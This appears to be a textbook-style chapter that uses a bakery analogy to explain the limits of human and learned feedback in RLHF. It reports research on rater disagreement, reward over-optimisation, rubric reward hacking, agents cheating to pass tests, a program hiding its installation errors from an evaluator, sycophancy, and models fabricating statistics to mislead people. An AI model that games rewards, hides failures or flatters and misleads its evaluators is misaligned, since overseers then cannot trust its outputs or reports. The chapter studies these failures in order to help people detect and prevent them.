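Most of these raters were ordinary members of the public. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that used experts instead. Three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that language models had given to invented messages about mental health. They first spent 90 minutes together practising with the marking guide. Each then marked every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy, and how clearly the answer stated the limits of what an AI can do.

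The raters agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and anything below 0.40 is poor by a common guideline. Pooling all the marks gave 0.269, so nearly three quarters of the variation came from the raters or from error.

The psychiatrists agreed least on the quality about an AI's limits, where alpha was −0.203, meaning they disagreed more than chance would produce. One strict psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. A more lenient one gave 170 answers a 4, and the strict one had given 163 of those a 2. According to interviews, they differed because the strict one wanted the program to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if it suggested professional help.

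Some of this disagreement would do no harm in training. This kind of correlation falls if one rater marks everything lower, and the most lenient psychiatrist's marks were on average 0.55 points above the strictest one's. That constant difference would have cancelled out if the psychiatrists had compared pairs of answers. But they also had different ideas of what makes an answer good, and those differences would have remained. One psychiatrist's marks for empathy and for stating limits rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.90, while another's were almost unrelated, at 0.05.

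Disagreement was also greater where mistakes do more harm. The marks deviated from their average by about 0.60 points for answers about hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

More calibration might not help, because some of the dispute is about values. As one psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Whether an AI must always say what it is is a question of standards, which no follow-up of patients would settle. A follow-up could test whether a reassuring answer delays treatment, as one of the psychiatrists worried it might. Rating the text alone mixes the two kinds of question together.

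The study used only three psychiatrists, and each rated every answer once, so it can't show whether they would repeat their own ratings. Jafari and colleagues present it as proof that such disagreement between experts exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. This is enough to show that hiring qualified people doesn't guarantee a consistent signal.

### When a verdict depends on how good the learner already is

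An oven treats a recipe the same way whether the previous cake was a triumph or a disaster. People often don't. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50, for punishment, and 50, for praise. In its first two attempts the dog behaved badly, fairly well or perfectly, depending on the group. In the third attempt it always took the same safe but slow route. The trainers' average marks for the first step of that route were:

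| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average mark for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad (walked through the green squares) | +9.8 |
| Alright (took the slow route) | −18.3 |
| Good (took the best route) | −10.8 |

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people mark an action by how much better it is than what the learner usually does. In symbols, this is the advantage over the current policy $\pi$:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

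$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ and then carrying on as usual, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected reward from behaving as usual throughout. The baseline here, $V^{\pi}(s)$, rises as the learner improves, unlike the baseline in the earlier discussion of judging decisions, which was the best possible action and never changes. Suppose three possible edits lead to cakes worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle edit has an advantage of +1 while the program always makes the worst edit, and −1 once it has learned to make the best one.

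The theory explains why the marks change sign, but it doesn't fit perfectly. Under the theory, a dog that repeats its usual route should get about zero. The trainers gave it −18.3, perhaps because they were losing patience.

This habit can be useful, because praise for a mediocre improvement shows a struggling learner which way to go. But it causes trouble for software such as TAMER, which treats every mark as a measure of fixed quality. As the trainer's praise tapers off, TAMER can lower its estimate of good behaviour and unlearn it. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed COACH, which uses each mark to adjust the policy straight away instead of building up a record of how good each action is. It reaches a policy that no small change can improve, provided that the marks are advantages. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can still perform badly under several kinds of feedback,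 including this one, and proved that a modified version converges (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, 2021).

The bakery should not combine marks out of ten from different months. A seven from March, when most of the recipes were dreadful, may describe a worse cake than a five from June. Comparisons mostly avoid this problem, because the chef judges both recipes against the same baseline, which cancels out. The chef's tastes may still drift. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues that models of human feedback need to allow for such changes, because people also learn during the exchange. Repeating a few old pairs in each new batch would reveal any drift.

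### Pooling people who want different things

The bakery could hire several chefs and train one reward model on all their comparisons. Suppose ten chefs rank a rich cake, a plain one and a light one like this:

| Number of chefs | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Rich | Plain | Light |
| 3 | Plain | Light | Rich |
| 2 | Light | Plain | Rich |

The rich cake wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, and the plain cake beats the light one 80% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the plain cake wins 65% of its comparisons, the rich one 50% and the light one 35%. A reward model trained on these comparisons will rank the cakes plain, rich, light, an order that none of the ten chefs gave.

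*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, in general, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks options by their average share of wins when it has plenty of data on every pair but doesn't know who made each comparison. This is a voting rule known as the Borda count, and as with other voting rules, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

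The plain cake is a reasonable compromise, so a ranking that nobody holds isn't always bad. A more serious problem is that comparisons don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 50, showing it gains users 9.2 points on average. But it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

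This happens with real training data. In the public dataset that Wu also used, raters chose the more helpful answer in about half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. But the second model could not recognise a helpful answer.

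### Which errors average out

Enough data will average out the errors in an expert's judgements if those errors are random. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model still learns the right order if the errors are independent and equally spread for every option. If a chef goes against a settled preference one time in five, the majority of five independent answers is right 94% of the time. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about adverts in chatbot answers and repeatedly split the judgements into random halves. The preferences estimated from the two halves correlated at about 0.97. This shows only that the result is repeatable, because a bias that everyone shares would appear in both halves.

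| Source of error | Random or systematic | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Careless clicks, wavering on close pairs | Mostly random | More answers |
| Favouring one position | Systematic if the layout is fixed | Shuffling the order, which makes the error random |
| Reacting to the wording | Systematic if the wording is fixed | Several wordings |
| Unsteady judges who are also more lenient | Systematic | Checking which way they lean before averaging |
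| Experts with different standards or aims | Systematic | Recording who gave each answer |
| Marks that depend on the learner's progress | Systematic over time | Side-by-side comparisons, repeated old pairs |
| A false belief that all the experts share | Systematic | Evidence from outside the panel |

Better statistical models can account for some of the systematic errors, for example by estimating how strict each judge is. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. When they ranked answers by the low end of that range, the harmful answer ranked higher in only 13% of the jailbreak cases, and the model recognised helpful answers about as well as before.

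Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, but argue that the models can't treat every inconsistency as the same kind of noise. A rating that changes with the wording still contains some information about what the person cares about, whereas a rating with no opinion behind it contains none. The model also needs data that can reveal the error, such as who gave each answer or how they answered the second time. A false belief that every chef shares doesn't show up in such data, so a panel of chefs with that belief can pass all four checks.

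## Optimising against a learned copy of the expert and knowing when to stop

Most of the program's rewards come from the reward model, a learned copy of the chef. Even if the chef never made a mistake, the copy would, because it learned from a limited number of comparisons. Training against the copy improves the recipes at first, but past some point the recipes get worse while the copy's scores keep rising. This is called over-optimisation.

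Assume for now that the chef always judges correctly, so the only errors are the reward model's.

### Why the best-scoring candidate disappoints

Suppose scores and true quality are jointly normal across the program's recipes (both follow bell curves), with a correlation of 0.7. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, a recipe that scores $z$ has an expected quality of $0.7z$.

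The best-scoring of 100 recipes scores about 2.5 on average, so its expected quality is only about 1.75. If the chef had read all 100 and picked the best, its quality would have been about 2.5. The shortfall arises because a recipe can reach the top of the list by being good, overrated, or both. Even if the reward model's errors average out over the whole list, they tend to inflate the top score.

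A longer search widens the shortfall. The best-scoring of 10,000 recipes scores about 3.85 and has an expected quality of about 2.7. That is still better than 1.75, so on these assumptions more searching always helps. Something else must explain why quality eventually falls.

Part of the explanation is that a policy can learn to exploit scoring errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. Of the two errors, a policy can learn to exploit only the bias, because it depends on features of the text. If the reward model overrates recipes that mention browned butter, the policy can learn to mention it in every recipe.

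### When a few errors are enormous

The bell curve has light tails, so very large errors are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether optimisation works at all can depend on this difference.

Suppose the errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does. If the program keeps only recipes that score above a threshold, raising the threshold eventually brings their average quality back down to that of an ordinary recipe, because a very high score is far more likely to come from a large error than from an exceptionally good recipe. If the errors are independent but light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising with the threshold.

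A KL penalty, which discourages the program from moving away from its original outputs, may not help. Suppose the program originally writes one freakish recipe in every million, and the reward model scores it 10,000. If training makes that recipe a thousand times more common, the average score rises by about 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, compared with 0.19 for always keeping the better-scoring of two recipes. The other 999 in every thousand recipes are unchanged, so the cakes are no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

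Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found light ones. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 and gain less than 0.03 in score. So these models show little sign of the catastrophic case. But the guarantee for light tails requires errors to be unrelated to quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are. Marks out of ten have an upper limit, which also prevents the catastrophic case, though not ordinary over-optimisation.

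### How quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can be optimised against a learned reward model before it gets worse. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against each small model and scored the results with the gold model.

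They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-$n$ involves no training, but it still changes which answers come out, by a KL divergence of

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To see why, we can rank every recipe the program might write by its score, from $u = 0$ for the lowest to $u = 1$ for the highest. A random recipe is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, so its density is 1. The best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average, over the best of $n$, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, $\ln n + (n-1)\ln u$. The average of $\ln u$ is $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

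The formula is exact if no two recipes tie, and is otherwise an upper limit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true divergence levels off while the formula keeps growing. If a program can write only ten recipes, all equally often, the divergence can never exceed $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$.

With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores:

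$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

$R$ is the improvement over the starting policy. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the improvement turns into a loss. Gao and colleagues found these shapes by trial and error, not from a theory. But the best-of-$n$ curve, which they chose using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

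Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for the recipe program:

| Recipes written, $n$ | $d$ | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The first ten recipes bring most of the benefit. Quality peaks at about 150 recipes and falls back to its starting level at about 24 million. With these constants, a bakery that samples a few hundred recipes and keeps the best therefore loses little quality to over-optimisation.

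Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. Its curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, which would be about 20 with the same constants, although in practice each method has its own. It also uses far more KL divergence for the same rise in score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal reward-model scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

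Quality probably falls because the program produces outputs unlike any that the reward model was trained on. Suppose that in all the chef's comparisons, the recipe with more butter was better. The reward model learns that more butter is better, so it gives a high score to a recipe with a kilogram of butter, which the chef would reject. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\beta$ to failures like this.

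Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A chef who makes 50 comparisons in an afternoon would need 40 afternoons to make 2,000, although the robot tasks needed only 700 in total. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that peak quality grew with the square root of the logarithm of that number. On that curve, each tenfold increase in comparisons adds a little less than the one before. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

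Doing without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve that describes reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now old, and the gold model was related to the models trained to copy it. A copy of a real person might be less accurate. The constants therefore don't transfer to a bakery, but the same rise and fall has appeared in much newer systems.

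### From reward models to model judges

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued that RLHF is barely reinforcement learning. A program that learns Go is rewarded for winning, so it can train for as long as its developers like. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), calls a language model's reward model "just a vibe check" because it scores answers by how much raters would like them, not by whether they solve the problem. He says developers can't run RLHF for long because the policy soon learns to exploit the reward model. He added that nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open-ended domain at scale.

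Since then, reinforcement learning with automatic checks has greatly improved language models in mathematics and programming. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), developers still depend on learned reward models, model judges and written criteria (rubrics) for open-ended tasks, and the resulting scores only approximate what people want. Rubrics have become a standard source of reward for these tasks, but policies exploit them too.

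Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to answer medical and scientific questions. In some runs a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, applied the rubric, and in others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, did. A panel of three leading models from different companies marked the answers as well, but its marks played no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and measured the share that all three panel members rejected:

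| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two thirds of the newly credited criteria were false progress. The score on HealthBench, which uses doctors' marking criteria, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the end of the run. The most common error was crediting an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion required the oven temperature and the tin size, a judge making this error might accept a recipe that gave only the temperature.

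A better judge cannot make up for what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when it applied the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when it judged the answers as a whole, without the rubric. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. A chef's checklist could easily have the same fault, because it's easier to list what a good recipe contains than everything that could spoil it. The panel consisted of models, and each setting had only one training run, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern.

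In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern on medical questions. The score from the judge used in training climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell. To counter this, they leave out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the policy can't rely on satisfying any one of them. In the science runs with their largest model, this raised peak quality by only about two points. Quality then fell 16 to 18 points, instead of about 22, so developers who use this method still need to know when to stop training.

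Some flaws in a judge matter more than others. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that sometimes marked empty or meaningless answers to mathematics problems as correct. They multiplied how often the starting policy wrote each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the kind with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first kind exploited in only 6. Suppose the copy of the chef wrongly approves 90% of recipes in verse and 30% of recipes with boastful titles. If one in every thousand recipes the program writes is in verse and ten have boastful titles, the titles earn about three false rewards and the verse about one, so the titles are the more urgent problem.

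Policies exploited these judges only on hard problems, where honest answers rarely earned a reward. The researchers had to plant the bad answers in the policy's training data because the policy almost never wrote them on its own. The test therefore predicts which flaw a policy will find first, but not how often policies find such flaws in ordinary training.

The flaw can be small. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. It did so in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to responses without it. The goblins did little harm, but they were noticed because users and staff complained, not because a test score fell, and a less visible habit might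 have lasted longer.

### Penalties and ensembles

The KL penalty is the usual defence against over-optimisation. Under the formula for the best policy, which DPO also uses, if the learned reward overrates a recipe by 1 and the penalty has a strength of 0.5, the policy writes that recipe $e^{1/0.5} \approx 7$ times too often relative to other recipes. At a strength of 0.1, the factor is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss from using a learned reward instead of the true one can grow exponentially as the reward errors grow or the penalty weakens.

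But the penalty discourages improvements as well as mistakes. It penalises an excellent new recipe as heavily as a bizarre one if the original program was equally unlikely to write either. In the 2022 experiments, a stronger penalty stopped the policy sooner but did not improve quality at any given distance from the starting point. Gao and colleagues conclude that the penalty worked much like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

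An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores the developer combines, for example by taking the average or the lowest. It helps when the models make different mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the errors are unbiased, the result of training on the average approaches that of training on the true reward as the ensemble grows. Adding more models does not remove an error they all share. Ten reward models trained on the same chef's comparisons may all misjudge olive oil if none of those comparisons included it.

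Experiments support this. *Helping or Herding* (2023) found that ensembles reduce exploitation but do not prevent several real examples of it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned mathematics from the combined verdicts of several models. Its reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but late in training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

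### Stopping on fresh verdicts

A developer can't find the peak in the panel's score by watching the score that training maximises. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score was highest at or near the end, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

The bakery can use the chef instead. At regular intervals, it asks the chef to compare recipes from the current program with recipes from an earlier version, without saying which is which. When the new recipes stop winning, the bakery goes back to the last version that won. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 5 percentage points, which is enough to tell a 60% win rate from a tie. Telling 55% from a tie takes about 400 comparisons. The version with the best result will also look somewhat better than it is, for the same reason that the best-scoring of 100 recipes does, so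 the chef should compare it once more on new recipes. The bakery must keep these verdicts out of the reward model's training data, because otherwise they are no longer an independent check.

Testing the reward model on old comparisons is less useful, because training changes what the policy writes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges did better on fixed tests but usually did worse once a policy was training against the judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that its developers adjusted until it matched people's labels on 80% of a small sample. It matched only 51.9% on the full set.

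The same paper reports agents that scored 100% on a set of tests by cheating. The developers noticed because the set included a case that no agent could pass without cheating. The bakery could similarly include a recipe that tells the baker to leave the oven off, and look for the fault if the reward model gives it a high score.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and compare how likely those answers are with and without the rubric. As the policy learns the rubric, the two probabilities converge. When they stop converging, further training is probably no longer improving the answers. In their four main runs, this signal and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. The signal only tracks whether the policy is still learning the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric omits.

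### Renewed labelling

Fresh verdicts can also repair the reward model, which might have helped the failed Pong program. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of repeated labelling from their reinforcement-learning curve. If a policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, its final quality rises by

$$\beta d \ln k$$

Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round.

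*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF, again with a large reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds. The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from its original version. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. The bakery should therefore keep a copy of the original program.

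Real people supplied the judgements in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a DeepMind study of a program that controlled a figure in a simulated house and had first learned by imitating people. Human partners asked it to build towers in 55,000 episodes, and raters marked the moments in the recordings when it made progress or went wrong. The team trained a reward model on these marks and used it to train a first improved program by reinforcement learning. They then collected and marked another 66,000 tower-building episodes with that program, retrained the reward model on both sets, and trained a second program, starting again from the imitator. Human judges rated each program above the one before, and the second scored higher than people doing the same task.

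This is good evidence that repeated human judgement can take a loop beyond what people do. But the raters watched towers go up or fall down in a simulator, so they didn't have to predict the outcome. The second reward model also had more than twice as much data as the first. The team did not collect all 121,000 episodes from the imitator for comparison, so the improvement may be due as much to the amount of feedback as to its freshness.

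According to the DeepMind team, people have to keep adding judgements during training. A chef who judged 50 recipes a day would need more than six years to judge 121,000.

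## When an output pleases the expert without being good

A reward model that copied the chef perfectly would copy the chef's mistakes too. If the chef wrongly believes that yoghurt keeps a cake fresh for a week, the program earns a reward for every recipe that uses yoghurt, and new verdicts from the same chef won't reveal the error.

A chef, unlike an oven, can be swayed by how a recipe is written. The program can therefore raise its reward either by improving the cake or by making the chef expect a better one, so training can increase the chef's belief error.

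### When the expert sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF does when the evaluator sees only part of what a program did. Write $h$ for the full history of events, $o(h)$ for the part that the evaluator sees, and $G(h)$ for the true total reward. The evaluator has a belief, $B(h' \mid o(h))$, about which histories could lie behind the visible part, and scores what happened as

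$$G_{\text{obs}}(h) = \sum_{h'} B(h' \mid o(h))\, G(h')$$

With enough comparisons, RLHF produces the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, which is the policy that looks best. The overestimation error of a history is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the truly best one:

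- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error but earns less true reward. It pays too much to look good.

Neither definition requires the program to intend anything. Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF prefers a worse policy to the truly best one, the worse policy must show at least one of the two failures. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. The result also covers DPO.

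In the paper's main example, a program installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. The program has already installed a driver, which is worth 1 point. It can stop there or try to install a second package, which brings the total to 11 if it works and −4 if it fails. It can also switch off error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the evaluator would rather know about it.

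If the log doesn't mention the second package, the evaluator can't tell whether the program stopped or hid a failure. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely values a silent log at $(1 - 5)/2 = -2$, which is better than the −4 for an honest error message. The table gives the average values for this evaluator, with an installation that works half the time, and for a very suspicious evaluator, with an installation that rarely works:

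| What the program does | 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion: true value | How it looks | 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion: true value | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs, showing errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs, hiding errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the first evaluator, the program learns to hide its errors, and the evaluator overrates it by 1.5 points. This is deceptive inflation. With the second evaluator, the best choice is to stop, but a silent log looks terrible to this evaluator. The program therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail and leaves the errors visible, to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and it loses the program 3.5 points.

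So suspicion doesn't always help. It would help with the first installation, where hiding errors no longer brings a benefit once the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. With the second installation, suspicion makes an honest program waste effort.

Both failures can happen with recipes. A recipe that omits how to get a very soft cake out of the tin looks better than it is. A program overjustifies if it sticks to butter because the chef can see that butter will work, when olive oil, which the chef undervalues, would make a better cake. The ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe is therefore one form of overjustification.

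### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If the evaluator's false beliefs cause the trouble, software could try to correct for them. Lang and colleagues tried this on four small installation problems in which ordinary RLHF failed. They gave the software the evaluator's exact beliefs, and it found the best policy in three of the four, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth problem, on the left of the table, the policy it found still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether error messages are on or off, so the evaluator's comparisons can't show how much each kind of success is worth.

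*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops the idea further with an example from an early RLHF experiment, in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Some evaluators saw the hand in front of the ball, believed it was holding the ball, and approved. Software that accounted for this mistaken belief could infer that the evaluators were approving of grasping, and stop rewarding the hand for hovering in front of the ball.

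They describe each history by a set of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball". Let $R_j$ be the value of feature $j$ to the evaluator, $\lambda_j(h)$ how far the feature is really present, and $\epsilon_j(o)$ how far the evaluator believes it is present. Then

$$\text{verdict} = \sum_j \epsilon_j(o)\, R_j \qquad\qquad \text{true value} = \sum_j \lambda_j(h)\, R_j$$

The software infers the values $R_j$ from the verdicts, using the evaluator's beliefs, and then applies them to what really happened. For example, the chef gave recipe A an 80% chance of rising and recipe B 60%, but the true rates were 50% and 70%. The software infers from verdicts of 0.8 and 0.6, together with those beliefs, that a risen cake is worth 1 to the chef. It then uses the true rates to value the recipes at 0.5 and 0.7, and correctly picks B.

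For this, the software needs to know what the evaluator believes about each output, and the verdicts have to cover everything that matters. If the chef has never suspected any recipe of making people ill, the verdicts can't show how bad that would be. The software also needs the true features, but the bakery doesn't know how often each recipe really rises.

Lang and Forré suggest getting both sets of features from the internal workings of a large AI model. One copy would read everything, and the other would imitate the evaluator's understanding. Developers could make the second copy by hiding from it what the evaluator can't see, prompting it to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model. Lang and Forré call this step the most speculative part of their proposal and did not test it. An approximate model of the evaluator might be enough, since Lang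 and colleagues had proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward, provided that exact beliefs would determine the reward.

### Sycophancy in preference data

Sycophancy means telling people what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five AI assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. When users answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

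To find out whether human judgements encourage this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these features to predict which answer the rater chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

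When a user is wrong, the preference for true replies conflicts with the preference for replies that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers comparing the same two replies also tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

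These workers did not hold the misconceptions, so the false answers weren't flattering them. They had no internet access and had to decide which explanation sounded right. A chef who isn't vain could make the same mistake about a confident paragraph on baking chemistry.

Whether training on such judgements causes sycophancy is harder to establish. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models from five families, taken from different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every model after it. Post-training includes imitation of example answers as well as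 preference tuning, so this result alone does not show that human comparisons are the cause.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether RLHF makes people worse at judging a model's outputs. In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering judged the arguments, with three minutes for each. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

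For the reading task, the researchers trained with two reward models. One had learned from people who judged similar arguments with no time limit, and the other from public votes on chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

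| Task and reward | Rise in evaluators' approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements without a time limit | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, public votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. In the reading task, they learned to invent convincing evidence and to argue for a wrong answer without contradicting themselves. In one case, a model made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. In programming, wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluator wrote. The evaluator accepted one program that passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but rejected the program that the model had written before RLHF, which passed 58.3%.

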